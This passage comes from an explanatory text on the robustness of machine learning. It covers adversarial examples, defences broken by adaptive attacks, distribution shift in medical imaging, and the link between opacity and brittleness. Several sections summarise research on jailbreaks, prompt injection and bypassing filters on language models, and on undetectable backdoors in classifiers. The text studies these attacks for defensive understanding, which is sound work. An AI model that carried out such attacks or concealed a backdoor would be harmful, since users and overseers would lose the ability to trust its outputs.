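ignoring constants and logarithms. To fit the data at all, roughly $n$ parameters can be enough. To fit them with a function that changes slowly, a model needs about $n \times d$.

The proof relies on a counting argument. In a high dimension $d$, a function that changes slowly gives almost the same output on almost every input. The chance that one fixed function of this kind matches $n$ noisy labels is therefore extremely small, about $e^{-nd/L^2}$ if its Lipschitz constant is $L$. A model with $p$ parameters can produce only about $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, so $p$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to match the labels.

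For the 60,000 handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, $n \times d$ is about 47 million. A network with 60,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28. But digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so the effective $d$ is smaller and these figures are too high for real data.

The law makes size necessary for robustness but not sufficient, and ordinary training produces vulnerable networks at every size researchers have tried. Among adversarially trained networks, larger versions of the same design usually rank higher for robustness. This fits the law but is weak support for it, because larger networks tend to do better at most things.

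### Why so many defences failed

A model that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to a stronger one. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the slopes are zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows slopes therefore fails, and the designers report that the model is robust. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the slopes as if it weren't there, and then make changes large enough to alter the rounded values.

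In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding slopes useful to an attacker. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 more defences, even though the designers had tried to test them with *adaptive* attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. The designers had an incentive to stop once their attacks failed. Bastounis and colleagues cite a defence from a top conference that Carlini broke in 2024 by correcting a single line of code.

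Croce and colleagues run the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. They accept only defences that leave usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't solve an optimisation problem for each input, because defences that break these rules often just make attacks harder to run. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, from 2020, lists four published defences with robust accuracies between 0 and 1.35 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for adversarial training from 2018.

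Even a standard attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness. In a tutorial by Croce and colleagues, one common attack leaves a model with 58 per cent accuracy on 50 images, and a stronger combination of attacks reduces this to 52 per cent. Croce and colleagues invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and want to record the best available estimate of each model's robustness.

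### Current scores for image classifiers

The best models in Croce and colleagues' tables are still far less accurate under attack than on ordinary images. The last column of the table below gives Bunzel's average for how much accuracy on ordinary images robust models lose compared with ordinary models of exactly the same design.

| Test | Largest change per value | Best robust accuracy | Same model, ordinary images | Average loss, in points |
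|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 out of 255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 out of 255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 out of 255 | 59.7% | 78.6% | 8.5 |

Published rankings differ on which model holds the CIFAR-10 record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the 73.7 per cent model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first. Bunzel instead puts MeanSparse first with 75.3 per cent, but Croce and colleagues list that model at 73.1 per cent. A later adaptive attack could explain the lower figure, though neither Bunzel nor Croce and colleagues give a reason.

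Progress has slowed. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44 per cent for the 2018 method to 66 per cent in 2020, but only reached 74 per cent in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount of data, and predicted that it would level off at about 90 per cent. They also tested people on some of the attacked images, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90 per cent too. The definition of an adversarial input assumes that the allowed changes never alter the correct answer, but changes of this size made some images stop looking like their original class. A fairer target is therefore about 90 per cent, which is 16 points above the best model's score.

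In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) concludes that common measures of robustness are poor indicators of how well models withstand real attacks. Meyers also finds that attackers can often generate adversarial inputs with few resources, which gives them an advantage over defenders, who have to spend resources on retraining.

### Language and multimodal models

Text has no natural equivalent of limiting the change in each pixel to 8 brightness levels. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and someone attacking a chatbot usually doesn't need to preserve meaning, so the attack can use almost anything a user can type. A chatbot's correct output is also harder to define than an image's correct label, so researchers typically count an attack as successful if the model does something its developer has forbidden. The attack may be a jailbreak, or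 a *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

Defences for language models have failed against attacks adapted to them, as defences for image models did earlier. In October 2025, a group including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than nine times out of ten against most of the 12.

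Separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs can make attacks much harder. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that, in a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, such filters reduced the share that succeeded from most to fewer than one in twenty. When it invited the public to try, four participants got through every stage of the challenge within about a week. Developers can block an attack once they know about it, so the hours of work an attacker needs may be a more useful measure for these systems than a single success rate.

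Models that accept images as well as text can have the same weakness as image classifiers, because an attacker can make many tiny changes to pixels. In 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues used other models to compute slight alterations to pictures. They reported that, in over 90 per cent of cases, the altered pictures made several of OpenAI's commercial models describe content the attackers had chosen instead of what the picture showed. OpenAI has since replaced those models, but the result shows that transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues found in small digit-recognition networks, also affected much larger models whose parameters the attackers could not see.

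## When the data in use differ from the data in training

A classifier can also fail when nobody is attacking it. A network that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's chest X-rays may do worse at another because the patients are older, the scanners differ, or the doctors record diagnoses differently. Each of these changes is a distribution shift, and the right remedy depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

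### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $P(x, y)$ be the probability that a patient's X-ray is $x$ and the correct answer is $y$. This splits into factors in two ways, where the bar means "given":

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

Suppose the training data come from a hospital where 20 per cent of patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 80 per cent of the patients with pneumonia and 10 per cent of those without it.

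- In *covariate shift*, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A new hospital has older patients and sees twice as many shadows, but a shadow means pneumonia as often as before.
- In *label shift*, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. In summer only 2 per cent of patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray.
- In *concept shift*, the rule linking inputs to answers, $P(y \mid x)$, changes. A new hospital counts every chest infection as a positive, so more of the shadows are positives.

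| Setting | X-rays with a shadow | Positives among the shadows | Shadows among the positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 24% | 67% | 80% |
| Covariate shift | 48% | 67% | 92% |
| Label shift | 11% | 14% | 80% |
| Concept shift | 24% | 90% | 84% |

Label shift also changes the probability that a patient with a shadow has pneumonia, because the disease has become rarer, but the hospital can correct for this without any new diagnoses. If the new rate of pneumonia is $\pi$, the share of X-rays with a shadow is $0.8\pi + 0.1(1 - \pi)$. If that share is 11.4 per cent, the rate is 2 per cent, and Bayes' rule gives the 14 per cent in the table.

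There is no such correction for concept shift, because the X-rays may look exactly as they did before. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes a test in which researchers created this kind of shift deliberately. In one variant of the test, which used patients from a hospital trust in Leeds, they counted other kinds of pneumonia as positives alongside COVID-19, which changed some of the correct answers but not the images.

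### A bound on the error in a new setting

Hospitals rarely know in advance which kind of shift they face. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for all of them when there are two possible answers. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that training could produce. For any $h$ in $H$,

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \text{err}_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda,$$

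where

$$d = 2 \sup_{h_1, h_2 \in H} \big| P_{\text{old}}(h_1 \ne h_2) - P_{\text{new}}(h_1 \ne h_2) \big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h^* \in H} \big[\text{err}_{\text{old}}(h^*) + \text{err}_{\text{new}}(h^*)\big].$$

The divergence $d$ measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change from the old setting to the new one. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the single classifier $h^*$ that does best across both settings.

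The proof has three steps:

1. Wherever $h$ is wrong in the new setting, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So the new error of $h$ is at most the new error of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of $d$, that rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher than their rate of disagreement in the old setting.
3. In the old setting, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their old errors.

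A hospital can measure the old error on its test data. It can estimate $d$ from unlabelled X-rays, because checking whether two classifiers disagree doesn't require the correct answer. (With a finite sample, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as the sample grows.) But $\lambda$ includes an error in the new setting, and *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) notes that nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without labels from that setting.

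The missing term, $\lambda$, can matter more than all the others. Suppose two new hospitals have X-rays just like the old one's, so that $d$ is zero. The first uses the old definition of pneumonia, but the second has swapped the codes for "positive" and "negative" in its records. A classifier with an error of 5 per cent at the old hospital has an error of 5 per cent at the first new hospital and 95 per cent at the second, where $\lambda$ is 1. No analysis of the unlabelled images could tell the two new hospitals apart, because the images are identical. Later work has not removed the problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a term of this kind as apparently inevitable in such bounds.

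### A shortcut in hospital X-rays

A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but not in the conditions people care about. The best-known medical example is in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

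They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of about 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

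On a test set that pooled X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931, much higher than on either hospital separately. Pooling raised the score because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 per cent of those from NIH. In the full data, about 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20 per cent of those without it came from Mount Sinai. Because of this imbalance, Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without considering the lungs.

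A network can easily learn this rule. The team trained one to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. Its clues included the label that technicians put on an X-ray to mark left and right.

To test whether the difference in rates was responsible, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test from the two hospitals. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network's score rose on the pooled test but not in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the team changed only the rates.

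The shortcut seems to have inflated the test score more than it harmed the network. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest score of the three networks in Indiana, 0.815, though that score is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. Curators labelled the Indiana X-rays by reading the reports, while software extracted the diagnoses at the other two hospitals, so some of the drop could be concept shift.

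The bound is also useless here because a network can easily tell which hospital an image came from. If $H$ contains a network that recognises Mount Sinai images and another that always answers "no", they disagree on almost every image from Mount Sinai and almost none from NIH. Half of $d$ is then above 0.999, so the bound allows an error of nearly 100 per cent. But the network trained at NIH still ranked the Mount Sinai images much better than chance.

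Performance can also drop within one hospital system. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report an AUC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 classifier on patients X-rayed between February 2020 and February 2021. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, with X-rays dated up to January 2022.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

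The sum and difference networks for the staircase light both got every test case right but gave opposite answers when the switches were halfway. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that full-size networks can also do equally well on a test but behave differently elsewhere. A training procedure that can produce many such models is called *underspecified*.

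In one study, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. All of them were about 76 per cent accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy was about 20 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Chance variation in a test of 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. The researchers found the same pattern in networks that detect eye disease, whose scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

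Underspecification arises when several models score about equally well on the test. Some of them may rely on shortcuts, but none has to. A developer who picks the model with the highest test score is then choosing almost at random among behaviours that the test didn't measure.

Training might still favour the right model. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that combine familiar elements in new ways. They agree that networks can represent many models that fit the training data and fail on other data, but argue that the one matching human expectations is typically the simplest. Their guarantees depend on this being true for some chosen measure of simplicity. The assumption seems risky for X-rays, where a rule based on whether the image came from Mount Sinai is simpler than any rule about lungs.

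### Benchmarks of natural shift

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, now known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set. The drop looked alarming because the researchers had tried to avoid any shift in the data.

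Much of the drop later turned out to have a statistical cause. The team had matched images by how often people agreed with each image's label, but estimated this from a few people per image. An image can get a high estimate by luck, so the chosen images were on average harder than they appeared. After correcting for this, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

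*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, countries and camera locations. In one, a network trained to find tumours in tissue slides was about 93 per cent accurate on slides from the hospitals in its training data, but about 70 per cent accurate on slides from another hospital. Retraining with different random numbers typically changed the accuracy on the other hospital's slides by about six percentage points, so underspecification is a problem here too.

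Despite these drops, the best models before a shift are often the best afterwards. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models' accuracy on the original and shifted data. For many shifts, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line after suitable rescaling, though the relation was weak for the tumour slides and for some artificial corruptions. Where the relation is strong, a developer can improve accuracy on the new data by improving it on the original data. This doesn't contradict D'Amour and colleagues, who compared models with similar accuracy on the original data.

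The line also doesn't give the new accuracy without labels. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), methods for estimating accuracy on unlabelled data still rely mainly on rules of thumb, such as how confident a model is or how often models agree. These signals come from the model under test, and the same shift may bias its outputs. The paper adds a second, more broadly trained model as a guide. This could help with unfamiliar images, but it can't detect that a hospital has changed its definition of pneumonia.

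### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on varied data has greatly reduced some of these losses. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, matched an older network's accuracy of 76 per cent on ImageNet. On drawings, paintings and other renditions of the same objects, CLIP scored 89 per cent and the older network scored 38. Since CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labels, it had less chance to learn quirks of that dataset.

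Another explanation is that CLIP had already seen drawings in training, because the web is full of them. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) by training CLIP models on web images after removing drawings and other renditions. These models did considerably worse on renditions, which means that much of CLIP's apparent robustness had come from seeing similar images in training.

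This makes "unfamiliar" hard to define for a model trained on much of the web. A test item is clearly familiar if the training data contain an exact copy, but they may instead contain a paraphrase, a translation or a solution to a problem of the same form. Even a developer who can search all the training data has to decide how close a match makes an item familiar. Researchers therefore often define the boundary by convention. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of training language models on logic problems, counts problems harder than those in the additional training as out-of-distribution. But accuracy also fell with difficulty when the researchers gave the models no example problems, so lower accuracy on harder problems needn't be due to unfamiliarity.

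The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is clear in small experiments where researchers control all the data. *SSA* (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear function from a few of its values, with slopes drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The models did well on new functions from this distribution, but their squared error rose sharply as the spread of the test slopes increased. Part of this rise is automatic, because the same percentage error on a slope ten times as large gives a hundred times the squared error. The experiment is also a poor guide to models trained on trillions of tokens, because their training data may include almost any range of slopes.

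Recent results on new tasks count in favour of the largest models. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules a player has to discover without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent around the test's release in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with its standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

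The foundation doesn't publish the games behind these scores, so memorised answers probably don't explain them. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim in Manning's textbook that deep networks can handle only inputs very close to their training samples, unless games with different rules count as "close". Developers can still train on similar games, and the gap between the two scores shows how much performance depends on the software around the model. The games were also designed to be solvable, whereas a hospital's records can change in ways that leave no clue in the input, and skill at new games wouldn't help a model detect those changes.

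### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could hand unfamiliar inputs to a person instead of answering. *Out-of-distribution detection* tries to identify such inputs, often by looking for low confidence or for internal activations far from those of every training class. Confidence is an unreliable sign. The digit classifier, for example, was 91 per cent confident about pure noise.

A network's activations may also differ less between classes when the images are unlike those in training. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) recorded which connections in a network contribute strongly for each class of image, then measured how much these records differ between classes. For one ImageNet classifier, the average difference was 0.365 on ordinary photographs and 0.064 on renditions. Renditions also tended to produce records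 close to those of photographs of the same class, which may make them hard to flag as unfamiliar. This small preprint tested few networks, and the difference it reports is not a measure of accuracy.

Detectors also don't need to flag every unfamiliar input. An X-ray from a new scanner may look very different and still be easy to classify. Concept shift can make the classifier's prediction unreliable even for an X-ray that looks ordinary. Detectors are weaker against an attacker, who can search for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors of adversarial inputs this way in 2017.

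### Shift that people cause

Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter given to a new user, whose mail differs from the mail the filter was trained on. That shift is accidental, but spammers can also cause one deliberately by rewording their messages to get past the filter. A shift that someone chooses or steers because they gain from the model's errors is called *adversarial distribution shift*.

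An accidental shift in the data may miss a model's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for them. If a spam filter wrongly accepts one message in a million, an ordinary user may never notice, but a spammer who finds that message can send it a million times. Past test results also become less useful sooner, because the attacker can respond to the model. The definition in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) lets the adversary choose the new distribution after seeing the model.

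People whom a model scores may also change their behaviour without wanting it to err. Research on *strategic classification*, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues introduced in 2016, assumes that an applicant with features $x$ presents the features $x'$ that maximise

$$v \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(x') \ge c] - \text{cost}(x, x'),$$

where $v$ is the value of approval and $c$ is the lender's cut-off. If approval is worth £200 to everyone and raising a score by 0.01 costs £40, applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.05. A lender that wants to approve original scores of at least 0.6 can set the cut-off at 0.65. But this turns down an honest applicant with 0.62 who didn't know about the game or couldn't afford to play it.

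Ben, whose repayment record was too poor for a loan, would gain from approval whether or not it was a mistake. If he starts paying his debts on time, he becomes a better borrower, and the lender mainly faces covariate shift. If he falsifies his record, the same features no longer indicate the same risk, which is concept shift. A fraudster who never means to repay gains only if the lender approves the loan by mistake, so that case is also adversarial.

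A model's decisions can change the data even if nobody tries to influence it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *performative prediction*. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and call the model *stable* if it is the best fit to the data it produces:

$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D(\theta)}\big[L(f(x; \theta'), y)\big].$$

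Suppose a lender predicts one default rate $\theta$ for a group of borrowers and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. The extra interest causes some defaults, so the actual rate is $0.1 + 0.5\theta$. If the lender predicts 10 per cent, 15 per cent default. Retraining on that result raises the prediction to 15 per cent and the actual rate to 17.5 per cent, and with repeated retraining both settle at 20 per cent. Ordinary monitoring then detects no error because the prediction matches the outcome, even though only 10 per cent would have defaulted if the lender had set interest as though nobody would.

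### Preparing for the worst distribution

*Distributionally robust optimisation* trains a model for the worst distribution in a chosen set $\mathcal{U}$, instead of for the training distribution alone:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[L(f(x; \theta), y)\big].$$

A model can be trained to perform well on the worst case in a set of possible data distributions, which could have the same labels at different frequencies. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) describes a method of this kind, in which the worst-case distribution put most of its extra weight on a few labels that were hard to predict.

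Protecting against the worst case can increase errors if that case never arises. One pneumonia detector misses 30 per cent of cases and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy patients, while another is wrong for 18 per cent of patients in both groups. If any rate of pneumonia is possible, the second has the lower worst-case error, at 18 per cent against 30. But it makes fewer errors overall only where more than 40 per cent of patients have pneumonia, which is above even Mount Sinai's rate. At Indiana's rate of 1 per cent, the first has an error of about 10 per cent and the second 18. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) makes the general argument that real shifts often don't go in the worst direction, so a model trained for that direction may lose accuracy unnecessarily. The argument is much weaker when an attacker picks the direction.

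The set $\mathcal{U}$ can also contain every distribution close to the training distribution $P$. The *Wasserstein-infinity distance* between two distributions is the smallest $r$ for which one can turn the first into the second without moving any point further than $r$. All distributions within $r$ of $P$ form a ball, and if labels stay fixed, the worst of them satisfies

$$\sup_{Q:\, W_\infty(Q, P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[L(f(x), y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} L\big(f(x + \delta), y\big)\Big].$$

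The left side is the loss under the worst distribution, and the right side is the average loss when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that they are equal, assuming that the inputs lie in a closed and bounded set and that the loss has no jumps that would prevent it from reaching its maximum. The argument goes in both directions:

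- Moving every input to its own worst point within $r$ produces a new distribution. No input has moved further than $r$, so this distribution is in the ball, and the left side is at least as large as the right.
- Any distribution in the ball comes from moving each input by at most $r$. None of these moves can raise the loss by more than the worst change to that input, so the left side is no larger than the right.

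Small adversarial changes to inputs are a special case of adversarial distribution shift, and adversarial training is distributionally robust optimisation over the distributions that such changes can produce. An adversary can also shift the distribution without altering any input, as when a spammer sends one existing message a million times.

An attacker has more freedom when the limit applies to the average move rather than to each move, a contrast that *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) also draws. Suppose four correctly classified inputs lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 from the decision boundary, and an input counts as an error once it reaches the boundary. If no input may move by more than 0.2, the attacker can cause two errors. If only the average move is limited to 0.2, the attacker can move the inputs by 0.8 in total, which is enough to cause three errors if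 the last input stays where it is. With no limit on individual moves, even an average of 0.1 would allow an attacker to move one input in a hundred by 10, leaving the rest unchanged.

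## Whether opacity and brittleness share a cause

Large networks are hard to explain and easy to fool. Opacity might cause the brittleness, or both might come from a common source, such as training that picks up patterns people don't use. They might also merely occur together, because people use large networks for tasks where a lot can go wrong. If opacity is the cause, making a network easier to understand should also make it harder to fool, but if the two merely occur together, developers would have to address each problem separately.

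### A transparent model that is easy to fool

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that is transparent and very easy to fool. Its data resemble the earlier example of an image with one bold mark and 10,000 faint pixels. The model averages the pixels and answers according to the sign of the average. That sentence describes the model completely, so it is transparent even by the standard of Søgaard, who counts a linear model with a million weights as opaque. As in the earlier example, the model is nearly always right on ordinary images and nearly always wrong under attack.

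Ordinary training produces models like this. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear classifier trained on similar data is more than 99 per cent accurate without an attack and less than 1 per cent accurate with one. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the mark.

Transparency still helps an engineer, who can calculate the worst possible attack from the weights and may also be able to repair the model. In a test on handwritten 5s and 7s, Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label. Training on just the pixels most closely related to the label produced a robust linear classifier without adversarial training. Adding more pixels raised accuracy on unaltered images but lowered robustness.

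A model can also be opaque and robust. Randomised smoothing guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, even if nobody can explain how the underlying network works. So opacity is neither necessary for brittleness nor enough to produce it, though it could still make brittleness harder to find and fix.

### Patterns that people do not use

The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggested that networks rely on faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Such patterns could explain both brittleness and opacity, because an attacker can reverse them with a small change and people can't make sense of an explanation that refers to them. If this is right, training a network to ignore small changes should also make it easier to understand.

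Tsipras and colleagues tested this by plotting the slope of the loss at every pixel. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but showed edges and other recognisable parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. They then altered images along these slopes much further than an attacker normally could. With the adversarially trained networks, the altered images often looked like real members of another class, whereas with ordinary networks they looked like noisy copies of the original.

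Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments exploratory, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about robust networks matching human vision rest mostly on visual inspection of images. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) instead measured how similar each network's gradients were to an independent estimate of which changes would make an image more typical of real ones. The similarity increased with robustness up to a point and then declined, so more robustness doesn't always bring more meaningful gradients.

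The link also works in reverse. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have gradients that look meaningful to people. This made the classifiers considerably more robust to attacks, and robustness increased the more closely the gradients aligned with human perception. This is stronger evidence for a common cause than the plots alone, because the researchers changed the gradients directly.

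But meaningful gradients remove only part of a network's opacity. An adversarially trained network has as many parameters as an ordinary one of the same design, and its gradient still only describes how the output responds to small changes in one input. If Søgaard is right that networks are opaque because of their size, adversarial training leaves most of the opacity in place. Adversarial training would help more if Boge is right that some of the opacity comes from what the network has learned.

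### Superposition as a common cause

Superposition, which makes neurons respond to several unrelated things, could also make a network easier to attack. If $v_j$ is the direction that stores feature $j$, and an attacker changes the strength of every other feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, the reading of feature $j$ changes by

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \delta_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

Suppose feature $j$ overlaps with 10,000 others by 0.01 each, some positively and some negatively. On ordinary inputs, few of these are active, and their effects partly cancel. An attacker who moves each of them by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the reading of $j$ by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$, which is enough to hide a feature of strength 1. This is the same sum as in the attack on a linear score, with overlaps in place of weights.

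Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features each network stored, so in these networks superposition and robustness each affected the other.

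Their evidence from a full-size image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct, because nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in a real network. They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and robust versions of ResNet18 and found that the autoencoders reproduced the robust versions' activations more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In one layer, attacked images also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as ordinary images. However, Korznikov and colleagues showed that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well without finding the right features, so its accuracy is an uncertain measure of superposition. A robust network may also have fewer features to store because it has dropped the fragile ones. Robust training would then reduce superposition even if superposition had not made the network vulnerable.

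Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in the input. Because they could recalculate the correct answer after every change, they knew that a successful attack had caused a real error. If $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the original class and the attacker's target, the best attack changes the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to

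$$w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j).$$

If all the directions were perpendicular, this would be zero for every class except $j$ and $k$. With superposition, the attacker also gains by changing evidence for unrelated classes.

Attacks found by following slopes closely matched the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This match is limited evidence, because the network was linear, and following slopes leads to the best attack on any linear network. A more informative result is that attacks transferred between networks only 5 per cent of the time when the networks arranged their features differently, but 98 per cent when the arrangements were very similar. The researchers also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, most of which they had built with a narrow layer.

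Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. For example, the model that averages faint pixels has no hidden layer in which to pack features, yet it fails almost every time under attack.

### Failures on unfamiliar data

A network might also be both opaque and unreliable because it has learned many narrow methods instead of one general one. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) looked for signs of this in gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, by having it add numbers of up to eight digits. The problems came in 64 kinds, one for each combination of lengths. For each kind, Sun scored every connection in the network by how much removing it harmed the answers, then compared the scores between kinds.

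The addition problems fell into roughly five groups according to which connections the model used, whereas a model with one general method should use much the same connections for all of them. This model used different connections when the first number was longer than when the second was, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 per cent. A full explanation of the model would have to describe several methods, any of which might fail on number lengths that weren't in its training data. But the evidence is a correlation in one small model, and Sun claims only that the link may be causal.

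Some failures have no such connection with opacity. Under concept shift, such as when a hospital changes its definition of pneumonia, a short checklist fails just as a deep network does, so in these cases opacity and brittleness may well occur together without sharing a cause.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Opacity can also hide a weakness that someone has put there on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests but has a *backdoor* that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it slightly, such as in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell use of the backdoor to applicants.

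Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results about whether the bank could discover the backdoor:

| | The bank can only run the classifier | The bank has every parameter and the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Models from two specific training methods, including one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer |
| What the bank cannot do | Find even one input on which the classifier differs from the version without a backdoor | Tell, noticeably better than by guessing, whether there is a backdoor |
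| Main assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm |

Both results concern a bank with realistic computing power. They depend on assumptions that are unproven but standard in cryptography, and much of online security relies on similar ones.

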